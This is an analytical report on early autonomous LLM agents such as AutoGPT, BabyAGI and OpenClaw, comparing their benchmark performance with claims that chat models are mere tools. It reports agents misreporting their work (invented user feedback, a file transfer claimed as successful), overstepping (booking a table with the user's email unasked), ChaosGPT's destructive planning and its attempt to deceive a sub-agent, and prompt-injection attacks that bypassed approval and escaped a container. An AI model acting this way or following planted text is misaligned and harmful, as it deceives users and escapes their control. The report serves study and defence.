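OpenAI taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests mainly through human feedback. Trainers wrote model answers and ranked the model's own answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusted GPT-4 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. For some prompts, another copy of GPT-4 also graded the answers against written rules, and GPT-4 was rewarded for refusing harmful requests and penalized for refusing harmless ones.

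OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On text snippets that tend to provoke offensive replies, GPT-4 gave toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Altman told the Senate that GPT-4 refused disallowed requests more than 99% of the time.

Neither the company nor Altman claimed that the training gave complete protection. OpenAI called its models "still quite brittle" after the main stage of training on human feedback, and wrote that further training had not fully prevented jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Altman acknowledged in his statement that the models could still generate disallowed content.

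The training also concentrated on the content of answers. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked at the hearing what counted as a harmful request, Altman named violent content, encouragement of self-harm and adult content. OpenAI did consider some harmful actions, since it also trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests about cybersecurity. But the figures measure responses to prompts that are recognizably harmful or likely to provoke an offensive reply. A loop divides a goal into small steps, and a harmful plan may include many that look innocent, such as searching the web or saving a file. A 99% refusal rate for openly harmful requests gives little information about whether the model would refuse these steps.

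### Human control

Altman's remark that ChatGPT "waits for someone to give it an input" appeared on 16 March, the same day that Richards created AutoGPT's repository. ABC News presented the remark as his answer to the fear of AI that makes its own decisions and plots to take over the world. Altman added that he did worry about which people would be in control. Good Morning America reported that he expected others to build similar technology without OpenAI's safety limits. In that passage he was concerned about rival developers, not about a customer who would write a program to supply the input.

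By the time of the hearing in May, the public had seen many such programs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, named AutoGPT in his opening statement and warned that its access to the internet and ability to write code could have drastic security consequences. He wrongly told senators that ChatGPT plugins, which he said OpenAI had released a month after GPT-4, quickly led to AutoGPT. Richards had already started the project when the plugins came out, and his program used the API.

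Later in the same session, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare and suggested it might be the loss of jobs. Altman answered that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that the two were easy to confuse, that people had a great deal of control over how they used it, and that it was good at tasks but not at whole jobs. He was not responding to Marcus's point about AutoGPT. Representative Ro Khanna told CNN (2023) that Altman had already used the same phrase about AI in general at a dinner with members of Congress, and that Altman's most helpful contribution had been "ramping down the hype".

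A person who starts AutoGPT in continuous mode chooses to use GPT-4, sets the goal and can stop the program, but does not choose the individual actions. Altman's statement in May is compatible with this kind of control, because he spoke of how people use the tool. His statement in March is harder to reconcile with it, because the model still ran only when given input, but a person no longer had to provide each input.

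In his written testimony, Altman said that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure of its technology, largely because the systems were "human-directed" and tried to follow their users' instructions. Human control could therefore be a source of risk, since people may direct a model towards things its developer never imagined. OpenAI kept some control by selling access through an API, which let it monitor requests and act against misuse. This applied to AutoGPT too, because its calls to GPT-4 went through OpenAI's servers.

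Altman also told the senators that responsibility lay with OpenAI, its users and the people who build products on its models. He proposed a licensing agency and safety tests for future models, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Models above some threshold of computing power or capability would need a licence. AutoGPT contained no model, so Richards would probably not have needed a licence to publish it.

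Marcus returned to the program later in the hearing, saying "Auto-GPT frightens me" and noting that OpenAI had not made it. He too wanted a check before such a product was released, and proposed that an outside agency require reassurance about the cybersecurity risks.

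## How capable were these agents?

In the spring of 2023, AutoGPT could do simple research on the web and write up the results, but it seldom finished anything longer. BabyAGI mostly produced lists and short texts. Later tests support these early impressions. In the most direct test, from November 2023, AutoGPT answered 22 of 466 questions correctly, only slightly more than GPT-4 did by itself.

### What users got out of them

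Most of the early successes were in market research. According to Gizmodo, people had mainly used AutoGPT to create lists and do simple research. One user posted a video of an agent researching headphones and summarizing the best ones.

*On AutoGPT* describes the few accomplishments that Mowshowitz found. Some people thought the program was good at market research, and faster than the usual GPT-4 or Bing interfaces. He also saw a claim that it could hold complex conversations with customers, but nobody reported using it for that. GPT-4 or Bing could already do almost everything he found, so the main benefit of the loop was perhaps that users had to prompt the model less often. He acknowledged that most people don't publish their results.

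Avram Piltch tested both programs for Tom's Hardware and found no practical use that they handled well. In his most successful session, he asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an imaginary web design company, including a privacy policy stating that the company collected no user data. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, AutoGPT had saved three HTML files. But the home page advertised a team of experienced developers that did not exist, and the privacy policy listed personal information that the company might collect.

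AutoGPT had planned the work, produced files in the right format and stopped at the end, but a person would still have had to rewrite every page. Piltch accepted some of the blame because he had provided few details. But a human designer would have asked for more, and he thought it a serious weakness that neither program asked follow-up questions. AutoGPT's users could type feedback whenever the program paused for approval, but they had to notice the problem themselves.

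The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent* describes a more capable run. The writer asked AutoGPT to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. When Google did not return suitable results, the program changed its code and tried another search engine. It also used the writer's email address to reserve a table without being asked. AutoGPT could therefore get around an obstacle at least sometimes, but in doing so it could go further than the user wanted.

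### How they failed

Both programs tended to repeat themselves. Piltch asked BabyAGI for five Windows 11 tutorials. It listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, then changed the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. These restarts follow from BabyAGI's design, in which the model rewrites the task list in every cycle. Piltch eventually stopped it by hand. AutoGPT's users similarly saw it keep attempting subtasks it had already finished. They also complained that it strayed from its task and left work half done.

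Invented results were harder to notice. When Piltch asked AutoGPT for a Windows tutorial, it proposed testing the draft on a group of users. He approved the step to see what would happen. About ten seconds later, the program reported that it had refined the tutorial in response to their feedback, although it had no users to ask. While building the website, it planned to upload the pages to a server it had no login details for, then described the file transfer as successful. As in BabyAGI's weather report, the loop treated the inventions as completed work.

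OpenAI charged for repeated steps as well as new ones. Piltch warned that BabyAGI could use up all of a user's credit if left running.

At the time, people usually blamed poor memory. Karpathy pointed to the limited context window, which he thought could make AutoGPT "go off the rails". Once the program drops an old message, the model may have no record of what it has already done. This explains the repeated subtasks well, but not the imaginary user feedback, because AutoGPT had proposed the user test only one step earlier, too recently for that message to have been dropped.

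### AutoGPT in simulated shops and kitchens

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested a modified AutoGPT. They replaced its commands with the actions available in two simulations and gave the model one to three examples of how to use them. The first, WebShop, is a copy of part of Amazon with about 1.2 million products. A purchase succeeds only if the product, its options and its price all match the request. The second, ALFWorld, is a text-based game of household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

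For comparison, the researchers used smaller models that had learned each simulation by imitating demonstrations. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed.

| System | Shopping (50 tasks) | Household (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained baseline | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 7.5% |

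The shopping result is effectively a tie, since GPT-4 led by less than one task out of 50. Its lead in the household games was much larger, 65 games to 41, even though it had only 35 steps per game and the baseline had 50. This is impressive for a general model that had seen only a few examples.

GPT-4 was also more cautious than the shopping baseline, which always bought something. It made a purchase in 34 of the 50 tasks and got 12 right. Few real customers would accept 22 wrong purchases out of 34.

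Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had shown potential for practical use. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because each simulation had a clear goal and a short list of valid actions. AutoGPT could fail in many more ways on a real computer. The researchers acknowledged that two simulations could not represent the full range of real tasks.

### AutoGPT on the open web

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tested AutoGPT on *GAIA*, a set of 466 questions that people find simple but tedious, each with one short answer. They used a version of AutoGPT from its public repository, with GPT-4 as the model. One question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial in 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The person who wrote it took eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer.

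The questions have three levels of difficulty. Level 1 questions usually take no more than five steps, Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten, and Level 3 questions can take any number.

| System | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Average time at Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 with plug-ins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 39 seconds |
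| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 11 seconds |

AutoGPT correctly answered 21 of the easiest questions (Level 1) and one of the 245 at Level 2. GPT-4 alone averaged about 13 at Level 1 and 6 at Level 2. AutoGPT's loop seems to have helped a little on short tasks and hurt somewhat on longer ones, while taking about 40 times as long. In their discussion, Mialon and colleagues call AutoGPT disappointing even at Level 1 compared with GPT-4 alone, but their table shows AutoGPT scoring higher at that level.

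The comparison with plug-ins is somewhat unfair to AutoGPT, which had to choose its own commands. ChatGPT's users had to choose plug-ins by hand, so the researchers picked the ones that seemed most useful for each question. GPT-4 therefore scored 30% with a person making one of the important decisions. Even so, the gap suggests that GPT-4 could do considerably more than it did in AutoGPT. Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, suspected that the program's prompt and its settings for GPT-4 were partly responsible.

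### Four similar agents

In the third study from 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents of their own instead of testing AutoGPT or BabyAGI. They intended these agents to be about as good as the ones then available to the public. The team was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which had run GPT-4 in a loop before the model's release. The team later became the independent organization METR. Two of the agents used the public version of GPT-4, one used a pre-release version, and one used Anthropic's Claude.

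Each agent attempted the same 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file to retraining a language model. Of the 48 runs, 9 succeeded and 3 partly succeeded. The 9 successes came from only 4 of the tasks. The agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed when something unexpected came up.

The agents failed in much the same ways that users had reported in April. They invented results, misdiagnosed errors and left out essential information when delegating work to copies of themselves. One agent ended more than half of its unfinished tasks in a repetitive loop.

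These loops are also evidence that memory wasn't the whole explanation. Three of the four agents had context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words, compared with the limit of about 4,000 words in AutoGPT's prompt. At least three of the four got stuck in loops, so at least two agents with the larger windows did.

An independent programmer later repeated most of the study with a new GPT-4 agent that could also control the Chrome browser. It completed the four tasks that the original agents had completed between them, and also created a Bitcoin wallet. The programmer skipped three of the hardest tasks, expecting the agent to fail. They also spent two or three hours improving the prompt while working through the tasks, so the extra success may partly come from tuning the prompt to them. Still, one person was able to build an agent with a different scaffold that did slightly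 better than the research team's.

### Why long tasks fail

Part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

```
P(success) = p^n

0.95^20 = 0.36
0.95^50 = 0.08
```

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would seem quite reliable to someone watching a few steps, but it would finish only 36% of 20-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks. To finish half of 50-step tasks, it would need to get 98.6% of its steps right.

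Error recovery greatly changes the result. If the agent still makes a mistake in 5% of its steps but notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage.

| Steps in the task | No recovery | Four in five mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

Recovery also affects the cost of each success. A 50-step run with GPT-4 cost about $10.50 by the earlier estimate. If every failed run uses all 50 steps, each success costs about $137 without recovery and $17 with it. The $17 figure leaves out the extra steps that repairs would take.

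An agent's steps are not independent, and this can make success more or less likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a paper from October 2026, describes experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first. The paper also warns that asking a model to reconsider can lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. AutoGPT relied on this kind of self-criticism, and Piltch found that it did not meet the standards it set for itself.

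METR's later research gives some idea of how far this simple arithmetic applies. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can run.

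*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) compares two such horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. The model could complete 59-minute tasks half the time, but tasks had to be as short as 15 minutes for it to succeed 80% of the time. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes, which is fairly close to 15.

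METR (2026) estimated that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. An earlier estimate was 5.4 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a calculation mistake was corrected in March 2026, so the exact figure may have changed again. Among METR's example tasks, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about one minute, and fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine. AutoGPT's users were asking for business plans, websites and a higher net worth, which would take a person much longer.

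### Was the scaffold or the model the limit?

The model and the scaffold both affected the results, and the tests give some idea of how much each contributed. When Yang and colleagues changed only the model, GPT-4 completed 48.5% of the household games and GPT-3.5 completed 7.5%, so AutoGPT's design could not make up for a weaker model. Mowshowitz and many other users had to run AutoGPT on GPT-3.5 because they lacked access to GPT-4, which probably explains some of their poor results.

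Changing the scaffold also made a large difference. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists scores for several GPT-4 programs on GAIA's 300 private test questions. AutoGPT scored 5%, and FRIDAY, a later program, scored 24%. The two programs may have used different versions of GPT-4, but GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, scored less than 7% by itself, so most of the improvement probably came from the scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues also found that scaffolds and prompts mattered a great deal, and warned that their results were not an upper limit on what the same models could do in better agents.

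However, better scaffolds did not bring GPT-4 close to the human score of about 92%. Newer models did much better. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used GAIA's 165 public questions, reported scores of 50.3% and 49.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in two scaffolds. The best score was 64.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. AutoGPT was thus a poor guide to GPT-4's abilities, but GPT-4 would probably have been an unreliable agent in any scaffold available at the time.

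To see what newer models did better, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before answering. GPT-4 repeated an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. Poor planning or a poor choice of command accounted for only 4 of GPT-4's failures. It could usually make a reasonable plan but was bad at changing the plan when something went wrong. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, although it was failing at harder tasks.

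The difference is probably due in part to training. GPT-4 learned mainly by imitating human-written text. An agent that learns by imitation can do well until it makes a mistake, which puts it in a situation unlike its examples and makes another mistake more likely. The baseline that Yang and colleagues used in the household games had also learned by imitation. In many of the games it failed, it repeated a pointless action, such as going to the same cabinet, until it ran out of steps.

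The human feedback used to train GPT-4 was mostly about single answers. From 2024, AI companies increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models on problems that take many steps. This gives a model practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which a scaffold alone can't provide.

Training has not completely solved the problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews research in which web agents succeeded at 40 to 50% of short tasks, but at less than 10% when the same tasks followed a long history of other interactions. The relevant information was often still in the context window. The agents mostly failed because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, much as AutoGPT had.

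A cleaner test would put the original GPT-4 into a modern scaffold and a modern model into AutoGPT's original code. That code is still public, but the original GPT-4 is harder to obtain. OpenAI has deprecated the March 2023 version with the 32,000-token window, which METR had tested, so researchers may not be able to repeat the 2023 experiments exactly.

Current agents can do some of the work that people hoped AutoGPT would do. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

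## What happened when the agents were given harmful goals or hostile text?

AutoGPT's weakness limited the harm it could do, but people could still give it harmful goals. Within a week of the launch, someone had told it to destroy humanity. By the summer, security researchers had shown that text planted on a web page could also redirect the program without the user's knowledge.

### ChaosGPT

An anonymous programmer modified AutoGPT and named the result ChaosGPT. The programmer gave it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. ChaosGPT's five goals were to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever.

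The user also chose continuous mode, so the program would not wait for approval. The Quint reported that the usual warning appeared, including the words "at your own risk", and that the user went ahead. A roughly 25-minute video of the run went online on 5 April 2023.

The model's first reply followed AutoGPT's ordinary format. In the text Futurism reprinted, the model wrote as its thought that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available. Its plan was to search Google, write an article about the results and work the weapons into its long-term planning. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The model then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

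Next, the program started a sub-agent running on GPT-3.5 to do more research on deadly weapons. The sub-agent replied that it was focused only on peace. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes how the main agent planned to deceive the sub-agent and told it to ignore its programming. When that failed, the main agent went back to searching Google by itself. By the end of the video, the program had achieved none of its goals, and its only results were two tweets on an account with 19 followers.

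A second video appeared about a week later. In it, the model wrote that destroying humanity might require power and resources it did not have, so it would start with a more achievable goal, manipulating people on Twitter. Its plan included hiding its true intentions, but it then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed" and added hashtags about domination and control. Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* reported that the account had about 2,600 followers by then and got fewer than 100 likes per tweet. The program is not known to have harmed anyone.

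The headlines exaggerated how much the run resembled a machine turning on people. The user wrote both the goals and the villainous character, so the run is not evidence that a language model would come up with such goals by itself. Journalists also relied on recordings that the user chose to publish. It is somewhat uncertain how the tweets were posted, because Futurism's list of the program's commands covers browsing, files, other agents and running code, but not Twitter. The program may have written a script to post them, or the user may have added a command or posted them by hand.

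In the recordings, the model was given an openly destructive goal and started planning and searching instead of declining. It failed because it lacked "both the intelligence and the means", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*.

### Refusals inside a loop

ChaosGPT is a poor test of Altman's claim to the Senate a month later that GPT-4 refused disallowed requests more than 99% of the time. The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which according to OpenAI was much more likely than GPT-4 to respond to such requests. Most of the individual outputs were also not disallowed content. A chat model should be willing to tell a student, for example, which nuclear bomb was the most powerful. The tweets are harder to excuse, since one called for eliminating human beings.

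If The Decoder was right about the model, GPT-3.5 accepted the goal when it ran as the main agent and refused part of it when it ran as the sub-agent. The prompts probably explain the difference. AutoGPT's long main prompt gave the model a villainous character and instructed it to choose the next command, which could be as harmless as a web search. The required reply format had no obvious place for a refusal, although the standard version of AutoGPT included a command that did nothing and another that shut the program down.

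The sub-agent received a direct request for help with research on deadly weapons, which was much closer to an ordinary chat message. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse such requests. This explanation is plausible, but a single run can't confirm it, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time.

Splitting up a goal creates another problem, because each step can be harmless on its own even when the steps together cause harm. If someone wants to harass a former colleague, an agent might look up where the colleague works, find the office's opening hours, draft a polite message and save it in a file. People ask for all of these things every day, and a model that refused them would be useless. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 partly by penalizing it for refusing harmless requests, so the training may even have made the model more likely to help with each step.

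AutoGPT's main agent could see the goals alongside each task, because the program repeated them in every prompt. Its sub-agents saw only what the main agent sent them, so delegation was the easiest way for a harmful purpose to go unnoticed. But in ChaosGPT's case, the main agent complied even though it had the whole plan, while the sub-agent refused a task that was alarming even without the plan. If the main agent had asked for a summary of a news article instead, the sub-agent would probably have written one.

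A refusal also has less effect in an agent loop than in a chat. In a chat, a person reads the refusal and decides whether to try again. In ChaosGPT, the refusal became one more result in the main agent's next prompt, and the model responded much as it might to a failed search, trying another wording and then another route. To stop the run, either the main agent would have had to refuse, or the scaffold would have needed a rule that ended the run when any agent refused.

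Refusal training thus gave other people some protection against a user with bad intentions, but it gives much less to a user whose agent takes instructions from a stranger. A request to delete a file or send an email is normal when it comes from the user, and the model may have no reliable way to tell whether it does.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in a web page, file or message that a model mistakes for an instruction from its user. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of text. Programmers can solve a similar problem in conventional database software by strictly separating commands from data, but nobody has found an equally strict separation for language models.

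A document pasted into a chat window can also contain hostile text, but the chat model only produces text in response, which the user then reads. AutoGPT could open pages that the user had never seen, put their contents into its next prompt and then run code or delete files. It also saved results to its long-term memory, so planted text could come back in later prompts. Nakajima's original BabyAGI was much less exposed because it did not read web pages or run commands.

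A few weeks after the programs appeared, the developer Simon Willison described in a blog post how attackers could use prompt injection to exploit agents such as AutoGPT. VentureBeat's *How prompt injection can hijack autonomous AI agents like Auto-GPT* reported that he had demonstrated an injection "guaranteed to work 100% of the time".

Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes a complete attack from June of that year. The researchers gave AutoGPT the harmless task of summarizing the text on a website they controlled. Text on the site caused the program to run code they had chosen.

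AutoGPT's approval step should have prevented this, but the researchers found two ways around it. An attacker could display false messages on the user's screen, coloured to look like the program's own. An attacker could also exploit AutoGPT's unreliable descriptions of what it was about to do, so that the user approved a different action from the one it took. Richards's team fixed the false messages in version 0.4.3. The descriptions are harder to fix because the model writes them.

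Some users ran AutoGPT inside a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the computer. Positive Security found that code could easily escape from some of these containers. OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity 8.1 out of 10 and traces it to a setup file that differed from the one in the official instructions. Version 0.4.3 fixed this flaw too.

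The escape was a software bug with an ordinary fix, but no update to AutoGPT could have made its model immune to prompt injection. Willison and Positive Security were giving demonstrations, which are not evidence that criminals were attacking AutoGPT's users.

### The safeguards of 2023

User approval was AutoGPT's main safeguard for stopping a harmful action before it happened. The warning about continuous mode, which skipped approval, might have deterred a careless user, but it didn't stop someone who wanted to see what the program would do, as the ChaosGPT video shows.

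The disclaimer in the *Auto-GPT* README is mostly about liability. It says the program may act in ways that do not meet legal requirements, and makes the user responsible for ensuring that it meets them. The user accepts all risks, including lost data, and agrees to cover the developers' legal costs if someone makes a claim against them. Disclaimers like this are common in free software, and it would be hard to give programs away without them. But they only help settle who pays for harm, and anyone else the agent harmed would not have agreed to them. Making the user responsible is also easier to justify when the user has approved every command than when the program has chosen hundreds by itself.

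Nakajima mentioned a safety agent as a future addition to his design, but the BabyAGI he released did not have one. Such an agent would presumably have been another prompt asking a model to check the tasks or their results. It might have caught openly harmful tasks, as the GPT-3.5 sub-agent did in ChaosGPT. It would have been less reliable against prompt injection, because the text that misled the main agent could also mislead the checker.

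This relied heavily on the user's patience. If each approval takes 90 seconds, as in the earlier example, a user would spend 75 minutes approving a 50-step run, and nearly all of the commands would be harmless. Users could easily avoid this work by using batch approval or continuous mode.

A post on Google's developer forum, *Is there an option or extension*, shows that someone who understands the risk of letting an agent act without approval may still want to turn the safeguard off. A web developer was using Antigravity, a more recent coding program, to automate software tests so that they could work on something else. The program kept pausing for confirmation, even when told to execute everything "immediately without asking". The developer understood the security reasons for the confirmations and had left them on for other work. This is one person's experience, and it is reasonable to skip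 approval for code one has already checked.

Approval probably works better when a program requires it rarely, for actions such as deleting files, sending messages or spending money, because the user then has a reason to look closely. AutoGPT required the same approval for web searches as for running code, so users got used to typing "y".

### OpenClaw in 2026

Prompt injection became a practical concern again with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. People give it instructions through messaging apps, and many let it use their email, calendar and files. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* describes prompt injection as the agent's most documented risk and one that the developers cannot fully remove. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić,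 June 2026) reported that an OpenClaw agent had been tricked by phishing.

Models have nevertheless become much more resistant to hostile text. OpenClaw's documentation page *Prompt injection* gives results from a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks on agents. The attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone may be higher.

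A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is:

```
1 - 0.995^200 = 0.63
```

OpenClaw's documentation also cites success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt their methods to the defences they face.

A public challenge had a better outcome. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting anyone to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. None of the more than 6,000 emails succeeded. At a success rate of 0.5%, about 30 would have.

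But the conditions favoured the assistant. Irarrázaval had instructed it not to reply to emails, so attackers had to overcome that instruction too. After about 500 emails, it also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise.

OpenClaw's developers still advise users not to rely on the model alone. They recommend requiring approval for risky commands and having a separate agent, which can run few or no commands, read untrusted text and pass on a summary. They also recommend running sensitive commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment similar to AutoGPT's container. Users have to switch the sandbox on themselves.

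## Did the episode refute the claim that a chat model is only a tool?

AutoGPT refuted the claim that people could use GPT-4 only as a tool, though specialists already had reason to doubt that claim because the Alignment Research Center had run the model in a loop before its release. AutoGPT did not refute the weaker claim that GPT-4 by itself was a tool, since the model still answered one request and stopped.

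It is easy to slide from the weaker claim to the stronger one. The reasoning would be:

```
GPT-4 pursues no goal across steps.
AutoGPT contains GPT-4.
So AutoGPT pursues no goal across steps.
```

Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false. This is the fallacy of composition, which means assuming that a whole must be like its parts. An example is concluding that a clock cannot show the time because its battery cannot.

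### When the inference from part to whole holds

It is sometimes sound to infer that a system lacks something because one of its parts does. A clock with a flat battery stops because no other part can supply power. If a model lacks a skill and nothing else in the system can provide it, the system lacks that skill too. AutoGPT completed few of the household games with GPT-3.5 but nearly half with GPT-4 in the same scaffold. Anyone who inferred from GPT-3.5's poor planning that AutoGPT would plan badly with it would have been right.

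Knowledge is a less clear case, because a scaffold can look things up. In OpenAI's chemistry test, GPT-4 could call a command to check which suppliers sold a compound, but it had to understand an error message and choose a sensible next step itself. A model's ignorance of a fact is therefore weak evidence about a system that can search the web. Poor judgement is better evidence, because it is harder for a scaffold to fix.

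Most of what GPT-4 lacked as an agent in March 2023 was easy to add. BabyAGI provided a goal, persistence and memory in 105 lines of code, and AutoGPT added ordinary functions that let the model take actions. If a safety claim depends on one of these parts being absent, it stops being true once someone writes the code to add that part.

### A verdict on each claim

The episode did not refute the claim that GPT-4 has no goals of its own, mostly because it did not test it. AutoGPT's users typed in the goals, so their runs could not reveal whether the model had others. Altman's actual wording, that ChatGPT waits for someone to give it an input, was a less accurate description of what people could do with the model, because AutoGPT's scaffold could supply every input after the user set the goal. Whose goal an agent is pursuing also makes little difference to the people it affects.

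The claim that GPT-4 can only produce text is true but irrelevant to users' safety. Even an instruction to delete a file is just text until the scaffold runs it. The claim is true whether the model is connected to nothing or to someone's bank account, so users can't rely on it to tell a safe setup from a dangerous one.

The episode didn't overturn OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of copying itself and gathering resources, because the agents were weak. The finding was about the model's skill, which a simple scaffold can't easily add, and the testers had examined the model in a loop. Later tests gave no reason to doubt it, since an agent that answered one of 245 moderately difficult web questions was unlikely to manage a network of rented servers. But the finding applied only to GPT-4, and people could put a better model in the same scaffold.

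The refusal figures are also valid, but they cover only responses to recognizably harmful requests. They miss the harm an agent can do through a series of ordinary steps or by following hostile instructions on a web page.

The episode showed that the claim about human control is false in one important sense, because nobody chooses or approves the individual actions in continuous mode. A looser version is still true, since the user sets the goal and can stop the program. But Positive Security's attack showed that even with approval switched on, a website's owner could get the program to run code while the user thought they were approving something else.

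### Looking for the agent in AutoGPT

In AutoGPT, the user supplied the goal, the model chose the steps, and the loop repeatedly prompted the model for the next one. If AutoGPT was an agent, two formal accounts of agency can help identify which part made it one, but the result depends on the system boundary, meaning which parts are counted as the system.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes.

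Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

```
Go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
Go left:  0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30
```

The mouse should therefore go right. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The mouse is an agent because it adapts in this way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

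The definition can also separate goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice. Its position is therefore only a means, and the cheese is the goal.

A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat AI systems trained with rewards the same way. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and is generally not an agent, but the training process is.

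Suppose AutoGPT's search command stops working while AutoGPT is trying to save a weather report. The table shows how the test's answer depends on where the boundary is drawn.

| What counts as the system | What happens when search breaks | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold without a model | It keeps sending prompts in the same way | No |
| One call to GPT-4 | The same prompt still gets the same kinds of reply | No |
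| GPT-4 and the scaffold over a whole run | The error goes into the next prompt, and the model may choose another command | Arguably, if it changes course |
| GPT-4, the scaffold and the user | The user can give feedback or repair the command | Yes |
| GPT-4 and OpenAI's training process | OpenAI may train the next version differently | Yes, but with OpenAI's aims instead of the user's |

GPT-4 together with its scaffold is the hardest case. AutoGPT changed its code and tried another search engine when Google returned no suitable restaurants in Lyon, which looks like adaptation, although GPT-4 did not change during the run. A strict reader could describe the whole program as a fixed rule that takes the history so far and returns a command, much like the finished thermostat.

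Several of Kenton's co-authors seem to take a broader view of adaptation. In the later post *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues rate language models highly for adaptation, partly because a prompt can teach them new things. On that view, AutoGPT passes the test when it responds sensibly to an error and fails when it repeats the same command.

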